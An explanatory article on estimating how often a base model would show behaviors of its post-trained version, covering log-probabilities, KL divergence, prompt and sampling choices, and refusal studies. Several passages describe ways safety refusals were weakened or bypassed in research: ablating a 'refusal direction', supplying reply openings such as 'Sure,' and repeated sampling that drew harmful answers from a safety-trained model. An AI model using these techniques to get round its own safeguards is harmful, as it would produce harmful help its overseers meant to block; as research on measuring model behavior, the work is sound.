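# Estimating how probable a post-trained model's behavior is under its base model

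## What is being estimated

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers build such a model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers, code and other writing. The result is a base model, which only continues text. According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), a base model that is asked a question may answer it, but may also repeat it or add further questions.

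Post-training turns the base model, which continues text, into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains the network further on example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. A model trained with any of these methods is a post-trained model.

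The Olmo 3 family is a convenient recent example because the Allen Institute for AI released every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected data, then a stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning come after these stages. The team included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare for post-training, so a checkpoint with "base" in its name may have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

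When a post-trained model does something, such as refusing a request or rechecking its own arithmetic, we want to estimate how often, if ever, the base model would do the same on the same prompt.

People estimate this probability to learn what post-training did. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish training that raises the probability of behaviors already within the base model's practical reach from training that changes what the model can reach. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning, under the usual constraint to stay near the base model, as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution. If that is right, the base model already produced many apparently new behaviors at some low rate.

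Refusal is a good example because many researchers had assumed it first appears in fine-tuning. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to each of three base models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the base models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for the matching chat models. Kissane and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning does not teach refusal from scratch, but they warned against relying on the exact rates because small edits to a base model's prompt can change its output a lot.

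### The probability of a text

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a completion of $T$ tokens. The model produces the completion one token at a time. At each step it computes a distribution over the next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, and a sampler draws one token from that distribution. The probability of the whole completion is the product of the probabilities at each step, as Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, set it out:

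$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The last token is a marker that ends the text. With that marker included, the probabilities of all finished texts add up to one.

Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so in practice everyone adds logarithms:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y_1 \mid x) + \log p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

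This sum is the sequence log-probability. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, and a difference of 2.3 nats is a factor of ten in probability. For example, a text of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. The logs of the three token probabilities are −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, which add up to about −4.6, the log of 0.01.

Length alone drives these numbers down. A text of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about one in a million, although no single step in it was unlikely. Any particular page of perfectly ordinary prose has a probability so small that it means little by itself. (Perplexity, a per-token average, is the usual correction for length.)

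The same log-probabilities give a way to measure how far apart two models are. Let $\pi$ be the post-trained model and $p$ the base model. The KL divergence from one to the other is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence of the post-trained model from the base model is the average difference between the two models' log-probabilities, post-trained minus base, for whole texts drawn from the post-trained model. The difference can be negative for a single text, but the true average is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Nobody can average over every possible text, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) addresses this estimation problem.

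The divergence depends on the order of the two models. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, it is 0.51 nats when averaged over flips of the fair coin and 0.37 nats when averaged over flips of the biased one. The divergence is infinite if the first distribution, the one averaged over, produces something to which the second gives zero probability.

KL divergence also matters here because many post-training methods include it in their objective. They maximize the reward minus a constant times $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$, which penalizes the post-trained model for moving away from its starting point. This penalty is why people talk about post-training as "redistributing" probability. But KL divergence is one number for the whole distribution, so it does not show which behavior became more common.

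### Why "could it?" is the wrong question

At each step the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Token probabilities are computed with exponentials, and the exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token has a positive probability at every step. A text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so every finite text that the generation rules permit also has a positive probability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) start from this observation in *The Invisible Leash?*. For any such text, the answer to "could the base model do this?" is therefore yes, even for the same refusal with every third word misspelled or a sonnet that nobody has written yet. Li and Liu likewise object that strict mathematical support, the set of texts with non-zero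 probability, is too weak a notion to draw any conclusions about capability from.

These probabilities can be extremely small. A single token whose score is 30 below the top token's has a probability under one in ten trillion. The probability of a longer output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it, so it can be smaller still.

The word "permitted" matters in that argument because people often restrict sampling. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Both methods give many texts a probability of exactly zero, but those zeros come from the sampler, since the network's own distribution has none. Any claim about what a base model "can't" do should therefore specify the sampling settings.

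So the useful question is "how often?", and it has at least three versions, which are easy to run together.

### One text, one prompt, many prompts

The narrowest quantity to estimate is the probability of one exact text, $p(y \mid x)$ in the formula above. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that computing it takes only a single pass of the network over the finished text, but that the probability of one specific harmful answer may not reflect how likely the model is to give harmful help in some form.

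What people usually want is the probability of the behavior. This requires a behavior test, meaning a rule, a program or a judge model that looks at an output and decides whether it shows the behavior. Write $B(x,y) = 1$ when the output passes. The behavior probability for the prompt $x$ is then the total over every text that passes:

$$s_p(x) = \sum_{y \,:\, B(x,y) = 1} p(y \mid x).$$

The literature has several names for this quantity. Jones and colleagues call it "elicitation probability". Wu and colleagues call it "verified-success probability" for correct answers, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call it "query-risk" for harmful ones. If the sampler changes the distribution, as top-p does, the sum uses the changed distribution.

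For any text $y$ that passes the test, $p(y \mid x) \le s_p(x)$, because $p(y \mid x)$ is one term of the sum. The probability of one wording of a refusal is therefore a lower bound on the total refusal probability, but it may be far below the total. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{282}$ texts of length 60, so even if only a tiny share of them are refusals, there are many possible refusals. A billion refusals with a probability of $10^{-12}$ each would add up to one refusal in a thousand answers.

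Nobody can write out the sum, but one can measure it directly with enough samples. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) drew 50 million short responses to each of 20 everyday prompts from a small Qwen model and labeled them for seven behaviors, such as using profanity or a Chinese character. In 108 of the 140 prompt-behavior pairs, the behavior appeared at least 500 times, with probabilities from about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$. Someone who read only a hundred outputs would have missed many of these behaviors.

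The widest version averages over prompts. Let $D$ be a distribution that says which prompts count and how much. Then the quantity is

$$\bar{s}_p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[s_p(x)\right].$$

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a special case in which the model always outputs its top-scoring token. Each prompt then contributes either zero or one to the average, and only the choice of prompt is random. The average has no definite value without a distribution over prompts, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise begins by fixing an explicit reference distribution.

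The 48% refusal rate that Kissane and colleagues report is also an average over prompts. They used greedy decoding, which yields one output per prompt, so the figure is the share of prompts refused. It doesn't show how often a base model would refuse any one of those prompts if sampled repeatedly. An average refusal rate of 50% could come from a model that always refuses half the prompts and never refuses the rest, or from one that refuses each prompt half the time. Similarly, an average of one in ten thousand could mean that a behavior is equally rare on every prompt, or that it is certain on one prompt in ten thousand and never occurs on the others. Jones and colleagues therefore look at the prompts with the largest behavior probabilities, which account for much of the risk in deployment.

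The quantity to estimate is usually the base model's rate of the behavior on a particular prompt, since someone has seen a post-trained model do something on that prompt and wants to know how often the base model does it there. If the claim is about a general disposition, such as a tendency to flatter users, the right target is the average rate over prompts. The probability of the exact text is seldom what anyone wants to know, but it is by far the easiest to compute, which explains a fair amount of the confusion in the area.

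### Accessible at what resolution?

There is still a sensible way to say that a behavior is or isn't "in" the base model, provided one fixes a threshold. Wu and colleagues choose a small positive number $\epsilon$, the resolution, and define the accessible set as the evaluated prompts on which the behavior probability exceeds it:

$$A_\epsilon(p) = \{x : s_p(x) > \epsilon\}.$$

The definition uses a correct answer to a question as the behavior, but it works for any behavior test. A natural choice for $\epsilon$ is around $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples one can practically draw, since behaviors much rarer than that will usually not show up. Training can then raise the behavior's probability on a prompt from below $\epsilon$ to above it without making any impossible text possible.

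Whether a model counts as showing a behavior can depend heavily on the probability threshold. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. When they took one greedy answer per request, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 samples per request at ordinary randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%.

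Li and Liu describe a looser version, "accessible support", which depends on a base model, a decoding policy, an evaluation signal and a compute budget. They present it as a diagnostic idea and say that it has no unique estimator. The version with $\epsilon$ is easier to work with because it sets a numerical threshold. But two prompts with behavior probabilities just above and just below $\epsilon$ are practically alike, so an estimate of $s_p(x)$, where one exists, is more useful than knowing only which side of $\epsilon$ it falls on.

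### A running example

It helps to have one case in which the right answer is known. The following one is invented, and so are all its numbers.

On one prompt $x$, a request that an assistant might decline, the post-trained model refuses 90% of the time ($s_\pi(x) = 0.9$), while the base model's true refusal probability is 2 in 10,000 ($s_p(x) = 0.0002$). Both figures are for sampling from the models' own distributions, without truncation or a change in temperature (the setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution), and the behavior test makes no errors. The refusal is accessible to the base model at a resolution of $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ but not at $\epsilon = 10^{-3}$.

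One typical refusal by the post-trained model is 60 tokens long. The base model gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 54 tokens and 0.02 to each of the other 6. This split mimics a pattern that Lin and colleagues found when they compared base models with their tuned versions. The two agreed at most positions and differed sharply at a few.

The base rate of 2 in 10,000 is far below what the experiment by Kissane and colleagues would suggest for refusals. A behavior that the base model showed half the time would need no special method, since twenty samples would be enough to estimate its rate. In a real case nobody would know the base rate, and the methods below are attempts to estimate it or to draw useful conclusions without it.

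Scoring adds up the base model's log-probabilities for the tokens of the refusal that the post-trained model wrote. Token-by-token comparison records how highly the base model ranks each token of that same refusal. Repeated sampling draws many answers from the base model and counts the ones that pass the behavior test. Importance sampling draws answers from another model that shows the behavior often, then weights each by the ratio of the two models' probabilities so that the average still estimates the base model's rate. Methods that work over many prompts, such as those of Wu and Hilton, search for inputs that produce a rare output, or estimate its probability by extrapolating from the network's internal values on ordinary inputs.

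## Choosing the checkpoint, the prompt and the behavior test

All of these methods require four choices: the checkpoint that counts as the base model, the prompt, the sampling method, and the behavior test, which decides whether an output shows the behavior. In the formula for $s_p(x)$, the checkpoint and sampling method determine $p$, the prompt is $x$, and the behavior test is $B$. Changing any of them changes the quantity being estimated.

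Published refusal rates for base models vary accordingly. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B refuse 48%, 35% and 16% of the harmful requests in one dataset. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) measured a refusal rate of 56% for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on a different set of requests. When they wrote the first word of the reply themselves, the same checkpoint refused 38% or 82% of the same requests, depending on the punctuation and spacing before that word.

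### The refusal study and its critics

*Base LLMs refuse too*, the source of the 48% average quoted earlier, is a useful example because it shows all four choices. The harmful instructions came from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and the base models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. Kissane and colleagues counted a greedy answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless requests, so the base models' refusals depended on the content of the request.

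They included LLaMA 1 because the web pages in its training data all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People have since posted a great deal of ChatGPT's output online, including refusals, and a model trained on later web pages could learn to refuse from those transcripts. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, though, while its chat counterpart, Vicuna, gave long moralizing ones. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma often refused much as a chat model would.

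Kissane and colleagues also computed a "refusal direction", the difference between the average internal activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. Adding it to the base models' activations raised the refusal rate above 88%. Removing it nearly eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models but not in LLaMA 1, so the older model may refuse by some other mechanism.

Readers objected in the comments that these might not be base models in the usual sense. The report on Qwen2, the next model in that family, says its pretraining data included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models, and commenters suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Someone then tried Pythia 12B, whose training data is public, and it refused 13% of the harmful requests. The best guess in the thread was that "Sorry, I can't help with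 that" followed by "I don't know how to" is very common on the internet.

LLaMA 1 and Pythia are strong evidence that a base model can refuse without training on chatbot transcripts. They don't show how much of Qwen's or Gemma's refusal rate comes from such transcripts, and comparing three models can't separate the causes because the models differ in size, age and maker. Contamination weakens the inference that a network would learn to refuse from text that people wrote for one another, though the 48% can still be an accurate measurement of those checkpoints.

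### Which checkpoint is the base?

Chatbot text can get into a base model's training data by accident. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added on purpose, but that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers by OpenAI models. So the base model had already been trained on a good deal of worked reasoning before DeepSeek began reinforcement learning on reasoning from this checkpoint.

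Developers increasingly build post-training behaviors into base models deliberately. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset of harmful web text rewritten as dialogues in which one speaker politely declines the other's request, so a base model trained on it would refuse by design. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that after midtraining focused on reasoning, its base model rivals fully trained models on hard math and logic benchmarks. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) gives a recipe for adding agentic traces to midtraining, before any fine-tuning.

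Olmo 3's midtraining data includes reasoning traces from QwQ, Gemini and other models. Training on another model's output is a form of distillation, so the Olmo 3 base model is partly distilled from reasoning models. Ettinger and colleagues found that the base model did better on tests when the midtraining mix included the instruction data and traces than when it left them out. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo's midtraining and long-document training together at 150 billion tokens, only about 2.5% of the first stage's total.

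Even a small training stage can change a probability by several orders of magnitude. Wang and colleagues found that "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's midtraining data. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the mix and repeated the midtraining from the same earlier checkpoint. The probability of "Okay" near the start of a reply fell from 0.15 to about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a factor of 300,000. Supplying "Chicken" as the opening word now triggered careful reasoning, and accuracy with that opening on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. Both the original and the retrained network would ordinarily be called base models.

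Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, followed one of their own models through five stages of pretraining. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real bugs in software repositories. It fixed 10% of them at the end of the second stage and 27% at the end of the third, the first stage to include records of agents at work. The third stage also introduced training on longer documents, so the agent records may not explain the whole improvement. A researcher who took "base" to mean the second-stage checkpoint would attribute this improvement to post-training, while one who used the third-stage checkpoint would attribute it to pretraining.

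The distinction between base and instruction-tuned models may still be worth keeping. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, grants that the boundary between their training data is fuzzy, but argues that pretraining data doesn't deliberately exclude bad reasoning and wrong answers, whereas developers select post-training data for correct ones. That seems right for web text, but much less clear for a midtraining mix that developers curated to make the later stages work.

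The choice of checkpoint should depend on the question. To learn what post-training added, use the last checkpoint before it began, whatever that checkpoint was trained on. Testing whether ordinary text is enough to produce a behavior requires an earlier checkpoint, which few developers publish. Olmo's developers do, and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists downloadable first-stage checkpoints for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, from about 8.4 billion tokens of training up to the end of that stage. Even these may not have been trained only on ordinary text, since Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents containing stock refusal phrases from Olmo's pretraining and midtraining sources.

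Several current model families include a published base model. Qin and colleagues tested the base weights of Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2.5. If a developer releases only the post-trained model, an outsider can't score text under the base model, compare the two models' token probabilities, draw base samples or compute importance weights. Testing another family's base model can show that some pretrained network has the behavior, but not how often the unreleased base model produces it.

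### What the prompt already contains

People prompt a base model with a request in roughly five ways. They can give it the bare question, format the question as a dialogue with the labels "User" and "Assistant", or use the chat template, the fixed layout with special marker tokens that the post-trained model expects. They can also put worked examples before the question, or write the first words of the reply for the model to continue. The model conditions on everything in the prompt, so each of these defines a different $x$.

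Even the plain layouts are not neutral, because the label "Assistant" affects what sort of speaker the network predicts. A commenter on the refusal study guessed that a speaker labeled "henchman" would refuse much less. With chat templates, the base model may never have seen the special tokens. When Ettinger and colleagues put such tokens in Olmo's midtraining data, the base model kept writing them into its answers and its scores dropped sharply, so they took the template out. Kissane and colleagues found that the Qwen base model handled Qwen's chat template well, but the Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given Gemma's, so they edited that template until it worked. For LLaMA 1 they used "USER" and "ASSISTANT" labels and left out the sentence that normally introduces a Vicuna chat. As a result, the three base models in the 48% average each had a different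 layout.

They had good reason to leave that sentence out. It describes a chat between a curious user and an assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". It doesn't mention refusing, but adding it to the plain labels raised Pythia 12B's refusal rate on the harmful requests from 13% to 100%. The model often refused by claiming not to understand.

Longer prompts can change a base model's behavior much more. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which contains a general description of a responsible assistant and three example exchanges, and put it before every question they gave a base model. GPT-4 then graded the answers to ordinary questions from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and ChatGPT graded the answers to 200 harmful requests for safety. With URIAL, the Mistral-7B base model averaged 4.63 across all the qualities, against 4.44 for the official fine-tuned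 version. The Llama-2-70B base model averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for its chat version, but the smaller Llama-2-7B base model scored slightly below its chat version.

The safety scores changed most. Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 with a simple question-and-answer layout, 4.29 with URIAL and 4.97 with an eight-example version of URIAL. The chat model scored 5.00. But one of URIAL's three examples is a request for advice on torturing a friend, followed by a sample answer that explains the ethical problem and suggests something better. The opening description also allows the assistant to refuse controversial questions. Using this prompt to test whether a base model declines harmful requests therefore means first telling it to decline them and showing it how.

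Removing the torture example doesn't fix this. Llama-2-70B scored 1.50 for safety with the simple layout and 4.88 with a version of URIAL whose only example was about renewable energy. That version kept the opening description, which probably caused most of the increase. URIAL is good evidence that these base models can produce an assistant's answers in a suitable context. But it measures the probability of those answers given the long prompt, and there is no way to work back from that to their probability given the question alone.

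With supplied opening words, one can work back. Let $c$ be an opening of a fixed number of tokens, and let $s_p(x, c)$ be the probability that a reply starting with $c$ shows the behavior. Wang and colleagues split the probability of a reply into the probability of its opening and the probability of the rest given that opening. Adding up over every possible opening gives

$$s_p(x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, s_p(x, c).$$

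Supplying an opening measures one of the $s_p(x, c)$ terms. Multiplying that term by $p(c \mid x)$, which takes a single pass of the network to compute, gives the opening's contribution to the overall rate. Suppose that in the running example the base model begins one reply in 10,000 with a particular apology and refuses in 80% of the replies that begin this way. Someone who supplies the apology will measure a refusal rate of 80%, which is 4,000 times the true rate of 0.0002. The apology contributes $0.0001 \times 0.8 = 0.00008$ to the true rate, and other openings contribute the rest.

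The real effects are also large. The 56% refusal rate for Olmo came from a plain "User" and "Assistant" layout. When Wang and colleagues started the reply with a space and "Okay,", the rate fell to 38.3%. Replacing the space with a period and two line breaks raised it to 81.9%, and the share of harmful answers fell from 42.4% to 0.2%. After the line breaks, the model tended to discuss the request before answering, much as the reasoning traces in its training data do. The same opening lowered refusals in the Qwen3 base models, so an opening that suits one model can't be used as a standard for others. The opening with line breaks also raised Olmo's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning.

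Post-trained models are also sensitive to layout. That reinforcement-learning version of Olmo dropped from 75% to 53% when Wang and colleagues switched it to a different standard math prompt. Giving both models the same prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because post-training may have tuned the post-trained model to use that prompt.

### Base and post-trained agents

The problem is worse for agents, which must issue commands, read the results and continue for many steps. Base models often produce malformed commands when run in software written for chat models. Qin and colleagues therefore presented each task as a document to continue, beginning with three steps from an instruction-tuned model's attempt at the same task. If the base model tried to submit without editing any file, or kept repeating a command, the software gave it a single hint.

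The format of the session record alone made a large difference. On a sample of 100 tasks, the Qwen3.5-35B base model solved 4% when the record was in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33% when it mixed ordinary headings with tagged commands. Starting the record with a prefix of three borrowed steps raised the share solved from 24% to 33%. Qin and colleagues stopped at three because longer prefixes began to reveal parts of the correct fix. Prefixes from a different model changed the scores by at most 3 percentage points, so the exact wording matters less than having a prefix.

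They then compared two base models with their post-trained versions on the full benchmark. The figures are percentages of all attempts, except in the re-editing row, which covers only attempts in which a test had failed.

| | Qwen3.5-35B base | Qwen3.5-35B post-trained | MiMo-V2.5 base | MiMo-V2.5 post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Ran tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
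| Re-edited the code after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Submitted explicitly | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |

In the table, the post-trained models test little more than the base models but persist much more. Qin and colleagues call this comparison descriptive and say that it doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the base models had the special document format, the borrowed steps and the hints, while the post-trained models ran in the standard software without them. The base figures do show that these checkpoints can often run tests and fix bugs after a few steps of someone else's work, though testing may be more common in those figures than it would be if the models had to start on their own.

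### Temperature and truncation

Temperature, written $\tau$, divides every score before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of $\tau = 1$, the sampler uses the network's own distribution. Lower temperatures favor the tokens that were already likely, and as $\tau$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues sampled refusals at a temperature of 0.6, and Qin and colleagues ran their base agents at 0.7. Both used top-p sampling with $p = 0.95$.

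Settings like these barely affect common outputs but can eliminate rare ones. For example, at every position in the running example's 60-token refusal, the base model might give one token a probability of 0.9 and five others 0.02 each. Suppose the refusal uses the most likely token 54 times and one of the others 6 times. At a temperature of 0.6, the most likely token's probability rises to 0.991 and each of the others falls to about 0.0017. Together, the six unlikely tokens become about two million times less probable and the other 54 about 180 times more probable, so the whole text becomes roughly 12,000 times less probable.

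If top-p sampling then keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 0.95, the favored token exceeds that limit by itself and the sampler discards the rest, so the refusal has a probability of exactly zero. If every refusal needs at least one discarded token, the behavior probability is also zero, and a million samples will contain no refusals. The same checkpoint at $\tau = 1$ without truncation would refuse about 200 times in a million samples.

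Lower temperatures can also inflate a rate. Suppose a base model starts its reply with an apology 30% of the time and always refuses after apologizing. The other 70% of the time it complies, using many different openings, none with a probability above 20%. Greedy decoding picks the apology every time, so the measured refusal rate is 1, although the true probability is 0.3. On the prompt in the running example, greedy decoding would almost certainly produce a compliant reply, giving an estimate of zero when the true rate is 0.0002.

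The 48% from greedy decoding in *Base LLMs refuse too* could therefore be much higher or lower than the average behavior probability on the same prompts, and we would need repeated samples to tell which. On one request in Wang and colleagues' test set, for help with committing a massacre, the Olmo base model refused in eight of eight samples. It refused in five of eight with "Okay," supplied after a space, and in none with "Sure,". Even eight samples give an estimate, though a very rough one, of the behavior probability for that prompt under those settings.

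A temperature of 1 with no truncation is the natural setting for studying what a network learned. Teacher forcing also scores text under this distribution by default, so a log-probability from scoring and a refusal rate sampled at a temperature of 0.6 describe different distributions. Sampling at a deployed product's settings makes sense when the question is about that product.

### Deciding what counts

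String matching requires the fewest resources of any behavior test and is the easiest to reproduce. Kissane and colleagues expected their list of opening phrases to miss some refusals, especially from base models, whose wording is less uniform, and also checked outputs by hand. String matching also has trouble with "incompetent refusals", which LLaMA 1 produced in the form of responses that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Whether to count these depends on how the researcher defines refusal. They probably don't count if the question is whether the base model withholds help because a request is harmful.

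Wang and colleagues looked for self-checking in math answers by matching word patterns such as "let me verify". The patterns matched 97% of Olmo's answers that began with "Okay" after the line breaks and 5% of those that began with "To". They warn that the patterns track wording rather than correctness, and that longer answers have more chances to match.

A program can apply a stricter test when the behavior has a checkable result, such as the final number in a math problem or a bug fix that has to pass a repository's tests. The program checks only whether the answer works, so detecting a behavior along the way, such as rechecking a step, still requires reading the text.

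For most behaviors that means a judge model. Wang and colleagues used WildGuard, a model built to label refusals and harmful content separately. When Olmo didn't refuse an unsafe request, WildGuard labeled 62% of the replies harmful if no opening was supplied, but only 1% if the supplied opening was the line breaks and "Okay". Treating every non-refusal as compliance would have badly overstated the harm in the second case. Judges also make mistakes, and when a behavior is rare, the judge's false positives can outnumber the real cases.

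Researchers also have to specify which text the test covers. A base model may continue past the assistant's reply and write the user's next message, so Wang and colleagues cut each output at the next "User:" label. They gave WildGuard the whole reply, including the opening words they had supplied. If the supplied opening is "I'm sorry", part of the evidence for a refusal comes from the researchers' own text, and a string match on opening phrases would count every output as a refusal, whatever the model wrote next.

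## Scoring the post-trained model's text under the base model

The method that needs the least compute is to score the post-trained model's text under the base model. One samples a completion $y$ from the post-trained model, appends it to the prompt $x$, and runs the base model once over the result, without generating any new text. One then reads off the probability that the base model assigns to each token of $y$ given the tokens before it. This procedure is known as teacher forcing. The logs of these probabilities add up to the sequence log-probability, $\log p(y \mid x)$.

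Because longer texts have lower sums, researchers who score long answers usually report perplexity, which averages over the $T$ tokens before undoing the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_p(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T} \log p(y \mid x)\right).$$

A perplexity of 1 means the base model gave every token in the text a probability of 1. If it gave each token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2.

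The log-ratio requires a second pass, with the post-trained model reading the same text:

$$r(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x).$$

Text that is equally hard for both models to predict cancels out of the log-ratio. For example, an unusual surname in the answer might lower the sequence log-probability by ten nats under each model, but this leaves the log-ratio unchanged. By the definition given earlier, averaging $r(y)$ over many completions from the post-trained model estimates $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$ on that prompt. The same average over the base model's completions estimates $-\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$.

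Formatting can affect these scores more than content does. Chat models end their turn with a special marker that the base model may never have seen. If the base model gives the marker a probability of one in 100 million, that one token lowers the text's log probability by about 18 nats. Leaving out the marker avoids this, but the result is then the probability that a reply begins with the text, whatever follows.

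The meaning of a score also depends on which model generated the text and which one scored it. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026), which proposes a new reinforcement learning method, also examines whether reasoning learned through reinforcement learning is new. The experiment samples 16 answers from each model and scores each answer under the model that generated it. These scores measure how strongly each model concentrates on its own typical answers. Testing whether the base model might have generated the trained model's answers requires scoring those answers under the base model.

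### One refusal, several numbers

For the 60-token refusal in the running example, the base model's log-probability is

$$\log p(y \mid x) = 54 \ln 0.9 + 6 \ln 0.02 \approx -5.7 - 23.5 = -29.2 \text{ nats}.$$

The probability of the text is therefore about 2 in 10 trillion. Dividing 29.2 by 60 gives 0.49 nats per token, a perplexity of about 1.6. The base model actually refuses this prompt 2 times in 10,000, which is far more often than the text's probability would suggest and far less often than its perplexity would suggest.

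The text's probability is the probability of one exact wording. It would take about 900 million different refusals, each as probable as this one, to reach a total probability of 2 in 10,000. The 54 easy tokens alone make the text about 300 times less probable.

Perplexity corrects for length, but its averaging hides the few tokens that matter. The six unlikely tokens account for 80% of the 29.2 nats, which perplexity spreads over all 60 positions. If the post-trained model added a 540-token explanation in which each token had a base probability of 0.9, the perplexity would fall from 1.6 to 1.15, even though the longer text would still contain the same six unlikely tokens and have a probability of only about $4 \times 10^{-38}$.

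The effect is much stronger in the long answers of reasoning models. In a 10,000-token answer with a perplexity of 1.360, replacing one ordinary token with a token that has a one-in-a-million probability raises the perplexity to 1.362. That change would be too small to notice on a plot, yet the token might be where the answer switches to a method that the base model almost never tries.

For the log-ratio we also need the post-trained model's probabilities. Suppose it gives 0.9 to all 60 tokens. Its log-probability for the text is then −6.3 nats and the log-ratio is 22.8 nats, all of it from the six tokens on which the models disagree. But post-training in this example made refusals only 4,500 times more common (0.9 against 0.0002), and the log of 4,500 is 8.4. The remaining 14.4 nats come from wording. For any text that passes the behavior test,

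$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{s_\pi(x)}{s_p(x)} + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, B = 1)}{p(y \mid x, B = 1)},$$

where conditioning on $B = 1$ means looking only at outputs that pass. The term with $s_\pi$ and $s_p$ is the change in how often the model refuses. The other term is the change in how probable this wording is among the model's refusals. Scoring gives the total and can't divide it between them.

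It does give a bound, though. The wording term, averaged over the post-trained model's refusals, is itself a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. If $\bar{r}$ is the true average log-ratio over those refusals, then

$$s_p(x) \ge s_\pi(x)\, e^{-\bar{r}}.$$

Wu and colleagues use a special case of this decomposition in a proof, where all of the model's outputs pass the test. The bound is valid but often too weak to be useful. If all the refusals in the running example had a log-ratio of 22.8, we would learn only that the base model refuses at least once in about 10 billion answers. With few samples, the estimate of $\bar{r}$ can also be inaccurate, and the bound may then fail.

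### What to compare a score with

A perplexity of 1.6 means little without knowing how the base model's own answers to the same prompt score, because some prompts have more predictable answers than others. The procedure therefore needs a comparison group. One can sample a few dozen answers from the base model, score them the same way, and see where the post-trained model's text falls among them.

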